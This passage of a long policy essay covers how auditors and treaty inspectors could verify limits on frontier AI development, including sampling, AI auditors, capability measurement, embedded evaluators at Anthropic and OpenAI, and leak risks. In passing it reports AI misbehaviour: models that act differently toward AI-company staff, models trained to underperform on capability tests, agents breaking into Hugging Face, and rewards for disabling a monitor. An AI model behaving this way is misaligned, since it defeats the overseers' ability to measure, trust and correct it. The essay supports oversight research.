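Even with a clear rule, auditors have to find the breaches. Suppose the company with a million chips runs 100,000 research jobs a month and 0.1% of them break the rule. If auditors recognise every forbidden job they see, they have a 63% chance of catching at least one in a random sample of 1,000 jobs and a 95% chance in a sample of 3,000. If they recognise only half, their chance with 3,000 jobs falls to 78%, and they need to check 6,000 to get back to 95%.

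Choussat and Khoja's advice to check the largest jobs first works much better against a big training run. If the company used its 14.6 million mislabelled chip-hours for a single job, that job would be near the top of the list. The company could respond by splitting the run into 10,000 jobs of 1,460 chip-hours and labelling them as safety research. The 100,000 safety and capability jobs use 219 million chip-hours in total, an average of about 2,190 each, so none of the forbidden jobs would stand out by size. But a tenth of all the jobs would then break the rule, and a random sample of 30 would include at least one of them with 96% probability.

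Financial auditors often use monetary unit sampling, which means picking random dollars instead of random invoices so that larger invoices are more likely to come up. AI auditors could pick random chip-hours in the same way. If a company has mislabelled 2% of its chip-hours, 150 picks have a 95% chance of including at least one of them, however the company divides the work.

This helps much more with rules about compute than with the nine-month rule or a limit on automated research, where the breach might be a short exchange in which a forbidden model suggests the crucial idea. Random checks are also poor at revealing new kinds of evasion. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads the nonprofit AI lab Transluce, made a similar point in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, saying that sampling AI interactions for human review does not let anyone anticipate new problems.

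Agents make the volume far larger. In August 2026, about 30,000 of them were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, which adds up to the hours of 126,000 people working 40-hour weeks. Mint reports that Anthropic's software analysed more than 1 billion agent decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system examines the agents' work afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reach a human.

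Spending ten minutes on each flagged transcript would require more than 400 full-time readers. If inspectors read only the final 50, they would depend on the company's software to choose the right ones, and the company built that software to catch dangerous behaviour by agents, not treaty breaches.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks auditors mainly need access to people. He told Krywko that giving auditors a million documents has the same effect as giving them none. The engineer who submitted a job can often explain it in two minutes, and a colleague can confirm or contradict the explanation. Chiodo also thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team. To audit a frontier company, the team would have to hire people whom the companies themselves are competing for.

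### AI systems as auditors

The obvious way to read so much is to use AI. Suppose an AI system examines all 100,000 jobs, catches 90 of the 100 forbidden ones, and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Human auditors would then have 1,089 jobs to check, about one in twelve of them a real breach. If they picked 1,089 jobs at random instead, they would expect to find about one breach. Even a mediocre AI reader would therefore help auditors find far more breaches, provided that people check what it flags.

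The AI Futures Project sees another advantage of AI auditors over human inspectors. Operators can shut down an AI auditor and wipe its memory after it has read confidential files, so it could report a verdict without retaining the secrets behind it.

The 90% catch rate is doubtful because a company that can run the same reader can rewrite its labels and code comments until they pass. Inspectors would have to keep their version private and change it often. Business Today reports that Anthropic acknowledges a risk in using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work. A model could miss the same problems as the agents it checks, or be biased towards them.

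Transluce reported in August 2026 that frontier models also behave differently depending on who the user appears to be. Its tests kept the tasks the same and changed only the user's identity. The effects were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers to people who appeared to be AI company staff. Older models sometimes showed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the user, but newer ones no longer do. A model that changes its behaviour for AI company staff might also do so for treaty inspectors, both when they test it and when they use it as a reader.

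AI auditors therefore look useful for deciding where people should look, but much less suitable for clearing a company. A person can check a flagged job in a few minutes, but if the AI auditor passes a job, nobody may ever look at it again.

### Whether pace itself can be measured

Auditors could worry less about individual jobs if they could measure how quickly capabilities were rising. A government that saw them rising too fast could tighten the quotas without knowing how a company had cheated. The AI Futures Project proposes using a single measure, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. It would like some of the tests to be private so that companies cannot prepare their models for them.

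The index is too imprecise to detect small or recent changes. In Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scores 154 points, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4. Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15.5 points a year on the company's own version of the index, according to *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of its Mythos Preview model. If the two scales are roughly comparable, the interval for Gemini 3 Pro spans about five months of progress. If an agreement halved the pace and a company cheated by advancing at 70% of the old rate, after a full year it would be about 3 points above where it should be, less than half the width of that interval.

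The answer also depends on the analyst's choices. In the same Anthropic data, growth speeds up by a factor of 1.86 if the analyst places the change of trend at the release of Claude Opus 4.5, and by 4.28 if they place it at the next model, Opus 4.6. The choice of measure matters too. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it compared.

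METR's study of Anthropic is the best attempt so far to measure the pace of AI progress from inside a company. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. To explain that gap, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or that the company may tune its models to tests less than its competitors do.

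METR also warned that the index may exaggerate real progress because it covers tasks whose results are easy to check, and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. An auditor using these figures to enforce a speed limit could tell that Anthropic had probably accelerated, but not whether it had exceeded, say, 1.5 times the old pace.

Even so, access to the company changed the estimate, which would have been 1.7 instead of 1.9 without the newest unreleased models. An outsider who tests only released models measures where the company was some months ago. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. This may partly explain why Epoch AI's public measurements showed no recent speed-up as of August.

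Companies' published figures about themselves are useful but easy to misread. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than double, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version, so the public statement could be true and still mislead readers. METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

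Anthropic's automation index has similar limits. Companies have no standard method for such ratings, so one company's 26% may not mean the same as another's. Measures of output are no better. A count of lines written exaggerates progress if models write code faster than people can review it, as The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports is happening at Anthropic. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends tracking a broader set, including how researchers spend their time, how much of the research budget goes to capital, and how often AI systems subvert their instructions or controls. Several measures moving together would be more convincing than any one of them.

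A company could also train its model to do badly on tests so that it appears to stay under a capability limit. The AI Futures Project suggests checking for this by giving the model some extra training on AI research tasks. If the model already has the ability, its scores should rise suspiciously fast. This check requires permission to retrain a copy of the model, which goes beyond read-only access. The project also wants AI auditors to search the company's research for signs that anyone trained the model to underperform. A simpler check is to see which model the staff use. If a new model scores no better than the old one but every research team switches to it within a week, the scores probably understate its ability.

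For now, measurements of pace could help governments adjust quotas once or twice a year, but they are too slow and too uncertain to replace a search for forbidden jobs.

### A trial with known answers

Having a company hide one training run would test whether auditors can find a large job, but testing their judgement takes many jobs of different kinds. For each rule, the company would assemble 1,000 job records from a past month. Of these, 100 would be from jobs its own staff had run to break the rule and given innocent labels. Before the trial, the staff responsible would write down what each of these jobs was for and seal the answers. Two teams of auditors would then separately examine all the records, with access to code, logs and messages and the right to interview the people involved. A third team would see only the jobs that an AI reader had flagged.

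The organisers would count how many planted jobs each team caught, how many ordinary jobs it wrongly flagged, and how often the first two teams disagreed. With 100 planted jobs, a catch rate of 80% would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, which is precise enough to tell a workable rule from an unworkable one. If skilled auditors with the same evidence disagreed about one job in five, the problem would probably be the wording of the rule, and more access would not fix it.

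The trial should then run again after the staff have learned how the auditors caught them, because a state would also learn from being caught. If auditors still found nine out of ten disguised training runs but only half of the disguised automated research, negotiators should base the agreement on chip-hours and accept that some automated research will go undetected.

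## Would auditors get the access and independence they need?

Auditors can judge only the records they are shown, and American AI companies have so far decided for themselves what to show outsiders. In autumn 2026, two of them promised to show much more. The arrangements that followed are the best evidence yet of the access auditors could expect, though the auditors involved came from research organisations, not a rival government.

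### Testing by invitation

At the start of 2026, most outside assessments of AI still relied on public information and products anybody could use, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). When companies did share private information, they usually did so under individual contracts that the public rarely saw. The companies could also influence when an assessment took place, what it covered and what the assessors published.

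In April, OpenAI stated that the final version of its GPT-5.5 model blocked every serious trick its testers had confirmed for getting it to help with cyberattacks. The UK government's AI Security Institute could not properly test that version, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's claim, as Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) complained. In June, METR (2026) disclosed that it had evaluated another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, under a nondisclosure agreement, and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post.

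OpenAI gave outside researchers more access after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software, in July. Two METR researchers and one from another nonprofit at first got two days on site, and later visits brought the total to six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). That is at most 18 working days between them. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. Their report still helped show the scale of the attack and how badly the agents had behaved, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The researchers could not have learned this just by sending questions to a finished model.

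### The September promises

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed on 12 September that every frontier company host embedded evaluators as a first step towards a slower pace. These outside assessors would work inside a company for a sustained period, with access close to that of an employee. They would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Amodei also thought that companies would agree on common standards more easily if evaluators could verify that each was keeping to them.

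Anthropic would take this step without waiting for its competitors. Sam Altman replied the same day that employee-like access was a good idea and that OpenAI would adopt it too, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questioned whether the industry should police itself at all. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A favourable external report might reassure investors, so the company had business as well as safety reasons to invite outsiders in.

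On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic describes the accord's auditor clause as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI describes it as an agreement to independent assessments of its safety controls, in a post quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Neither description includes employee-like access or a government right to pick the auditor. The accord is voluntary, although President Trump called it "morally binding", according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. A company could therefore comply with the accord while giving auditors much less than Altman had promised two weeks earlier.

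### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access. The company said it wants to be accountable for its decisions but cannot publish everything behind them, such as details of its compute and training. Evaluators would see that information and publish their evidence and conclusions about the risks.

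Anthropic has given six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems broadly comparable to what its own risk assessment teams use, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues working on the same risks.

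METR can publish without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can ask METR to remove only a few kinds of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may then tell readers what kind of information was removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified.

Not every evaluator at Anthropic gets these terms. The company is setting up three tiers, and METR is so far the only organisation in the top one. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but can still publish without permission. In the lowest tier, organisations such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's consent to publish the results. A company could say it "works with independent evaluators" under any of these arrangements.

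Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the comparison weakens the company's case, because a large bank gets whole teams of examiners with rotating staff and decades of practice. In his view, six people cannot audit a frontier AI company. Another security specialist, John Strand, welcomes the arrangement and hopes it will become standard. Both comments appear in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*.

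Krell is probably right that six people will miss things, given the volume of records at such a company, but METR can be useful without reading everything. It found that Anthropic's public risk report understated the acceleration, and it was able to publish that finding even though it was unwelcome for a company that presents itself as cautious.

A more important limit for a treaty is that the benchmark for METR's access is what Anthropic's risk teams can see. If managers hid a training run from those teams, METR might miss it too, since it sees roughly what they see. Whole-lab inspection requires the wider view that a chief information security officer has.

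### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November. It signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models. Depending on the assessment, they can use model checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code, training data, monitoring systems and technical documents, and speak with the staff responsible. OpenAI describes these as "some of the same internal resources" that its researchers use. The first assessments cover whether models do what their developers intend (alignment) and the safeguards on models during training and internal use.

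Apollo has published the most detailed terms. It will have six people working within OpenAI for four months. That comes to roughly 500 working days, nearly 30 times the on-site total of the Hugging Face inquiry. The team will examine four claims:

1. Training did not give models a reason to subvert their developers' intentions.
2. Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
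4. If a model did reason about subversion, OpenAI could detect it.

To test the first claim, for example, Apollo can look at the tasks OpenAI gave a model in training, the model's written reasoning and the rewards it received. If the model earned a high reward after disabling a monitor, training may have taught it to do so again. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo can also send its own questions to checkpoints from the middle of training. An evaluator with only the finished model cannot tell when a bad behavior began.

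But Apollo can use this access only for the agreed claims, for specific models and for set periods. OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, or to protect security or intellectual property, but not merely because the information looks bad. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest names.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the rules on publication. Apollo will publish two reports with its methods, its conclusions and the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask for the removal of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it in conversation only if it establishes the information independently or gets a formal attestation, a statement in which OpenAI vouches for it. If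 OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

METR's work at OpenAI is narrower in subject than its work at Anthropic. It will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests missed. METR sets its own priorities within that run. The two organisations have also provisionally agreed to an assessment of the systems that monitor OpenAI's models.

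Transluce will look for gaps in the tests OpenAI uses to check alignment after post-training. Goodfire will study the numbers inside models to help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, and of the four, it is the least like an audit.

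### How far this falls short of employee-like access

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees (WXPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators have to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive.

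Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, adds that OpenAI often approves the individual members of the assessment teams. It also quotes a footnote in which OpenAI concedes that METR's assessment will be less extensive than METR had proposed in October. METR had wanted independent researchers, ideally, to have the same access to infrastructure and code, including the training code, as an employee working on similar questions.

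OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet. A spokesperson told NPR that the company expects to deepen these relationships. She added that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that OpenAI has a process for providing statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, wrote that the assessors get deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they matter most for the safety claims under review.

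The critics are right that the programme falls short of Altman's promise, since an employee can usually ask a colleague a question without first checking whether the colleague is on a list. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and thinks highly of the assessors, but he notes that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. He hopes the pilot will lead to the fuller version. Assessors have gained some independence since June, when METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish. OpenAI has now accepted that it cannot remove a finding from Apollo's reports just because it is embarrassing.

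### Three dismissals

At the start of October, after the promises and before the pilot, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, linked their dismissals to their contact with outside evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the Hugging Face inquiry. He wrote that the company told him the reason was the way he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites ‘significant breach of trust’* (2026).

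Balesni wrote that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. The third researcher, Jasmine Wang, said that OpenAI had dismissed her for opening an executive's email. She said she still had access from earlier work because she had been unable to get the IT department to remove it.

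OpenAI said its firings of three safety researchers "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but followed an investigation into violations of its rules on sensitive information (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company told NPR that all three had violated policies more than once and that the misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* notes that OpenAI referred to a further breach of trust but didn't make clear whether it had told the researchers what the breach was.

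Outsiders cannot settle this dispute, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and METR declined to comment. The fear that OpenAI would use the case to pull back from METR has not come true, since the two signed a new agreement six weeks later. But the dismissals could still affect what employees tell evaluators. OpenAI's employees now know that two colleagues who dealt with outside evaluators lost their jobs and say nobody told them exactly what they had done wrong, so some employees might answer an evaluator's direct questions but volunteer nothing else.

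Even if OpenAI was right, its staff need to know which information they may share. A written rule could allow them to give an accredited auditor any record within the audit's scope and protect them when they do. The dispute would then be about whether a record was in scope, which a third party could decide.

### Choosing and paying the auditor

An auditor with excellent access can still go easy on a company she hopes to work for again. Both companies chose their own evaluators. Brundage and colleagues worry that companies will shop around for favourable auditors, and want standard terms of engagement that prevent it. They also propose that auditors disclose their financial relationships and that people observe a cooling-off period before moving between an AI company and an auditor. A separate body would set standards for the auditors and could revoke their accreditation. Their model is the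 Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of companies listed on American stock exchanges.

Payment is a more difficult problem. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), one AI company said it had paid some private consultants for evaluations but had not made payment depend on their findings. Even without such a condition, an evaluator that earns a third of its income from one customer knows that a harsh report might lose it that customer. Brundage and colleagues therefore call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. One possibility is for all frontier companies to pay a levy into a common fund, and for a regulator to appoint the auditors and pay them from it.

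Anthropic's standard for independence is that evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. The operational condition is hard for embedded evaluators to meet, because they work in the company's offices and on its laptops. Apollo will also run its tests at OpenAI with tools and computing power that OpenAI provides. According to a report by The Information, relayed by Mowshowitz, OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire, one of the four assessors, for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down. The sale would have made OpenAI the owner of one of its own assessors.

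A treaty would remove most of these problems, because each state would choose and pay its own inspectors, who would not need the company's goodwill to get their next contract. But they would depend on their own government, which might prefer them to find violations by its rival.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues, who include people from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mostly draw conclusions only about a particular system. At higher levels, they assume less and examine the whole organisation.

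AAL-1 matches the best practice of early 2026, and the paper recommends it as a starting point for all frontier AI. AAL-2 requires more private information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at its risks. The paper recommends this level as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out that the company was deceiving them about anything important.

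Suppose a company claims that its model refuses to help with cyberattacks. If an auditor relies mostly on the company, she tests the copy it supplies and trusts that customers get the same one. With more access, she can compare that copy with the one in the company's production systems and read the records of who approved its release. To rule out deception, she would also have to know that nobody had doctored those records or swapped the model before her visit.

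METR's access at Anthropic looks close to AAL-2, because METR can use internal systems without relying on the company's summaries, and it examines the company's practices as well as its models. Apollo's pilot is harder to place, but is probably between AAL-1 and AAL-2. Apollo's access to training records goes well beyond ordinary testing, but it examines four fixed claims, and OpenAI chooses the models, periods and staff. Neither arrangement comes near AAL-4, and neither company has claimed that it does.

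| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Audits proposed in *Frontier AI Auditing* | Whole-lab inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | Anthropic | OpenAI | Accredited auditors on standard terms, to prevent shopping for a lenient one | Presumably the other state |
| Who pays | Anthropic provides hardware and offices; its policy rules out financial dependence | OpenAI provides tools and computing power for the tests | Full disclosure of financial ties; a search for alternatives to payment by the company | Presumably the other state |
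| What is visible | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams can see | Records on four claims, for selected models and periods; approved staff | Model internals, training, use of compute, governance records and staff, as the audit requires | Offices, data centres, code, logs, messages and staff |
| Who may publish | METR, without approval and with narrow redactions | Apollo, but OpenAI can have confidential evidence removed | The auditor, in a standard format; full version for the board and sometimes regulators | Inspectors would report to governments; publication would need separate rules |
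| Who can withdraw access | Anthropic | OpenAI; the pilot lasts only four months | The company, unless a law, insurer or government customer requires the audit | The host state, at the risk of ending the agreement |

The assurance levels raise a difficulty for Choussat and Khoja, who consider robust verification completely feasible with the records that companies already keep. A treaty inspector has to assume that the host may be trying to deceive her, so she needs something like AAL-4, which Brundage and colleagues do not think anyone can yet provide. The two positions may be compatible, because AAL-4 covers every important claim about safety and security, whereas an inspector may only need to know whether a company has trained a large model without permission. One narrow question should be easier to answer with great confidence than hundreds of broad ones. Still, the people who do this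 kind of work for a living are less optimistic than Choussat and Khoja.

### Checking a safety claim and enforcing a limit

The companies agreed to these evaluations partly because they can benefit from them. If an OpenAI model is secretly working against its developers, OpenAI wants to know. It also needs to win back trust. California's attorney general sued the company in November over what he called a "loss of control", citing 80 incidents, including the Hugging Face break-in. An assessment by credible outsiders might help persuade customers and officials that OpenAI has improved. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) similarly describes outside assessments as a way to confirm claims about safety or add evidence for them.

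A treaty inspector would be checking compliance with a limit that the company might prefer to break. If she finds a violation, the company loses a model it has spent heavily on, and perhaps its position against competitors. Its managers therefore have no reason to show her the relevant files, and might try to keep her busy with irrelevant ones.

The fictitious company Northfield, which disguised a forbidden training run as a load test, shows how much the terms of access matter. Suppose the Chinese inspector had worked under terms like Apollo's. She would have had records only for the models and periods in the agreement, and Northfield would not have listed the model it was hiding. She could not have sorted all the jobs in the data centre by size, or read the company's chat channels, so she would not have seen the messages about a failed machine at three in the morning. She could have asked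 to interview the two engineers only if she had learned their names, and even then Northfield could have offered her somebody else.

The auditor would have done better with the terms METR had at Anthropic. She could have walked around the office and asked people what they were working on. She might have had enough access to notice that 10,000 chips were missing from the research teams' plans. But if Northfield had kept its risk staff away from the job scheduler, she would have had no right to see it either.

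The exceptions in the pilots would also cause problems in a slowdown agreement. OpenAI can withhold information to protect its intellectual property, and Anthropic can remove details of model architecture from METR's reports. These conditions are reasonable for a published safety report. But the best evidence of a forbidden training run is the training code, which is also among a company's most valuable secrets. If a company could withhold the code on those grounds, it would have a respectable excuse for hiding a violation. An agreement would need to let auditors examine the code without removing it from the company's premises, and to treat a refusal as a possible breach.

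The companies' consent also has to last, but Anthropic and OpenAI can end their arrangements if they come to regret them. Four months is much shorter than any slowdown worth negotiating. A law could take that choice away from the companies, and by November, Amodei had turned to proposing principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Under a treaty, the American government could order a company to admit Chinese inspectors, but the government would then hold the power to shut them out.

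### What the pilots can test

The pilots are still worth watching for anyone who wants to negotiate a slowdown, because they will be the first sustained attempt by outsiders to understand a frontier company from within. If METR's six people still cannot follow how decisions are made after half a year at Anthropic, inspectors who need an interpreter and face a hostile host will have little chance of doing so.

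The results would be more useful if each evaluator logged every request for access, how long the answer took, and the reason for any refusal. Suppose Apollo makes 200 requests in four months and OpenAI grants 180 of them within two days, but 15 of the 20 refusals concern the same training run. Readers who saw only the approval rate would miss that pattern. Apollo has already promised to list the questions it could not assess, and it can report when OpenAI declines to vouch for something an employee said. Negotiators could use these records to decide which rights a treaty must spell out.

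The pilots will also provide evidence of how candidly employees speak to evaluators. Evaluators could count how many employees approach them unprompted and check whether that number falls after a critical report. At OpenAI, they could compare what approved interviewees tell them with what they hear from employees they had to request. If the requested employees regularly raised problems that the approved ones had not mentioned, a treaty should let inspectors choose whom to interview.

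A clean report would be weak evidence that a company isn't cheating. If METR finds no hidden training run at Anthropic, there may have been none, or METR may have been unable to see it. Nobody has asked METR to look for one. The pilots also involve American organisations in American companies that invited them, so they provide no evidence of how a Chinese developer would treat an American inspector, or how either government would behave if it were helping a developer hide its work.

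Anthropic could bring its arrangement closer to what auditors would do under a treaty by accepting a limit that hampers its work. For example, it could forbid its researchers to use its newest model for a month and ask METR to find out whether they obeyed. Staff would be tempted to cheat, and METR would have to catch them using the ordinary logs. The company's managers would still want METR to succeed, so the exercise would test whether auditors can catch disobedient employees but not whether they can catch a company that is itself cheating.

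## What would rival states learn from each other's inspectors?

An inspector with enough access to find a hidden training run will usually also learn how the company trains its models. At Northfield, the Chinese inspector only needed to see that the code behind the supposed load test adjusted a model's weights. The same files would have shown her the model's design, the mix of data and any trick that made the run cheaper than a Chinese one. METR's staff see similar information at Anthropic, but METR does not build competing models or work for a foreign government.

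A state has to reveal information to prove that it complies, and revealing some of that information makes it less secure. The Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance*, calls this the transparency-security tradeoff. How bad the tradeoff is depends on how sensitive the information is, how much a check reveals beyond what it needs to, and how much the other side's spies already know.

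The conflict between inspection and secrecy has damaged arms control before. Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations inspectors partly because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security apparatus to attack his regime. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification system, in part because inspectors would have needed deep access to the civilian biotechnology industry and its trade secrets. Baker and colleagues observe that states have historically cared more about leaks that threaten their security than about leaks of trade secrets. In AI the two are hard to separate, because a better training method is a company's trade secret and may also be part of its country's strategic lead.

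### What could leak

The table sorts the main kinds of material by their likely value to a rival state and by how easily whole-lab inspection would expose them.

| Material | Value to a rival | Exposure to an inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Very high: a working copy of the product | Low: far too large to memorise, and most checks don't require them |
| Training methods and model designs | High | Very high: they appear in code, logs and chat |
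| Results of failed experiments | Moderate to high: they save a rival the same mistakes | High: the logs record failures too |
| Training data and practice tasks | High | Mixed: easy to describe, hard to carry away |
| Security weaknesses | High, because they help a rival steal everything else | High for anyone with a security chief's view of the company |
| Customer data | Usually low, but very high for military or government customers | Low, unless inspectors open individual requests |
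| Number and location of chips | Moderate; higher if armed forces depend on them | Very high: this is often what inspectors come to check |
| Staff: who knows what, and who is unhappy | Moderate: useful for recruiting spies | High: interviews reveal it |

A model's weights are the most valuable thing an inspector could take, but she would need a storage device, because a model with 1 trillion weights fills about 2 terabytes. A training method is much easier to remember. A change that took a team six months to discover may fit into two sentences, which a competent inspector could repeat to her government that evening. Other advances are hard to transfer, such as a library of 100,000 practice tasks or software that engineers have tuned to one kind of chip.

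A small leak about a company's security weaknesses could lead to a larger one. An inspector who can see as much of the company as its security chief might be unable to copy the model weights, but she could learn which server holds them and which administrator ignores the rules. Her country's hackers could then use that information to steal the weights.

### Do states have these secrets already?

Choussat and Khoja argue that inspection would change little because AI secrets are already easy for states to steal. Employees move between companies, publish research and discuss breakthroughs on company-wide chat. A state could bribe or coerce insiders, break into networking software, or hide spyware in hardware before it reaches the data centre. Choussat and Khoja expect the secrets of any country that races ahead to leak until its rival has equally good algorithms.

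If they are right, the Oxford report's reasoning supports them. A check does the host no harm if it exposes only what the other side's intelligence services have already collected.

There is good evidence that theft happens. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Over about a year he had copied thousands of pages about the company's AI chips and software to a personal account while working with Chinese start-ups. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had entered an internal OpenAI discussion forum the year before and taken details of the company's technology, but had not reached the systems where it builds its models. More recently, an OpenAI engineer was accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room, which suggests that insiders remain a problem.

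Rivals can also learn from a model without entering the company. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Training on a model's outputs, known as distillation, can pass on some of its skills but does not reveal how the developer produced them. The copier therefore still has to wait for the next American model before copying again.

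These cases show that a state can steal some secrets, but not that it can steal nearly all of them. Ding could take only what one engineer had access to, and the forum hacker could see only what staff chose to discuss there. The continuing American lead of several months might mean that important methods stay secret, although China's shortage of chips could also explain it. Public cases probably understate the losses, because successful spies are less likely to appear in court records, but nobody outside the intelligence services can say by how much.

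### A thief and a lawful visitor

Occasional theft shows a rival a company's work only at one point in time. Ding's files described Google's systems as they stood in 2022 and 2023, and anyone who received them would have had to work out what still mattered. An inspector can read this week's logs, ask why a team changed a setting, and return next month to see whether the change worked. When an engineer explains something to clear up an inspector's suspicion, the explanation may teach a rival more than the code does.

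A company can fight theft by restricting access, vetting staff and watching its networks. The AI Futures Project wants countries to use part of a slowdown to strengthen such defenses. A treaty that guarantees inspectors the same information would undo much of that protection. The side that is ahead would lose more, since American inspectors in Shenzhen would probably learn less that is new to them than Chinese inspectors would in San Francisco.

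A stolen method would do less damage during a slowdown than in a race, because using it for a large run on declared chips would breach the agreement. It would mainly help a hidden project or a state preparing to quit. Lawful access also gives governments evidence they can use without revealing an intelligence source. The Oxford report notes that a state which discovers a violation through espionage may keep quiet about it, because an accusation could reveal its source.

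Choussat and Khoja are therefore right that secrecy would be imperfect even without inspection. But their conclusion that inspection would be close to the status quo seems too strong for training methods, because a rival's knowledge of them would go from partial and often outdated to nearly complete and current.

### How arms inspectors worked around secrets

Choussat and Khoja's main precedent is nuclear arms control. They reason that if inspectors could count warheads in Siberia and North Dakota, inspectors can check work logs in Silicon Valley and Shenzhen.

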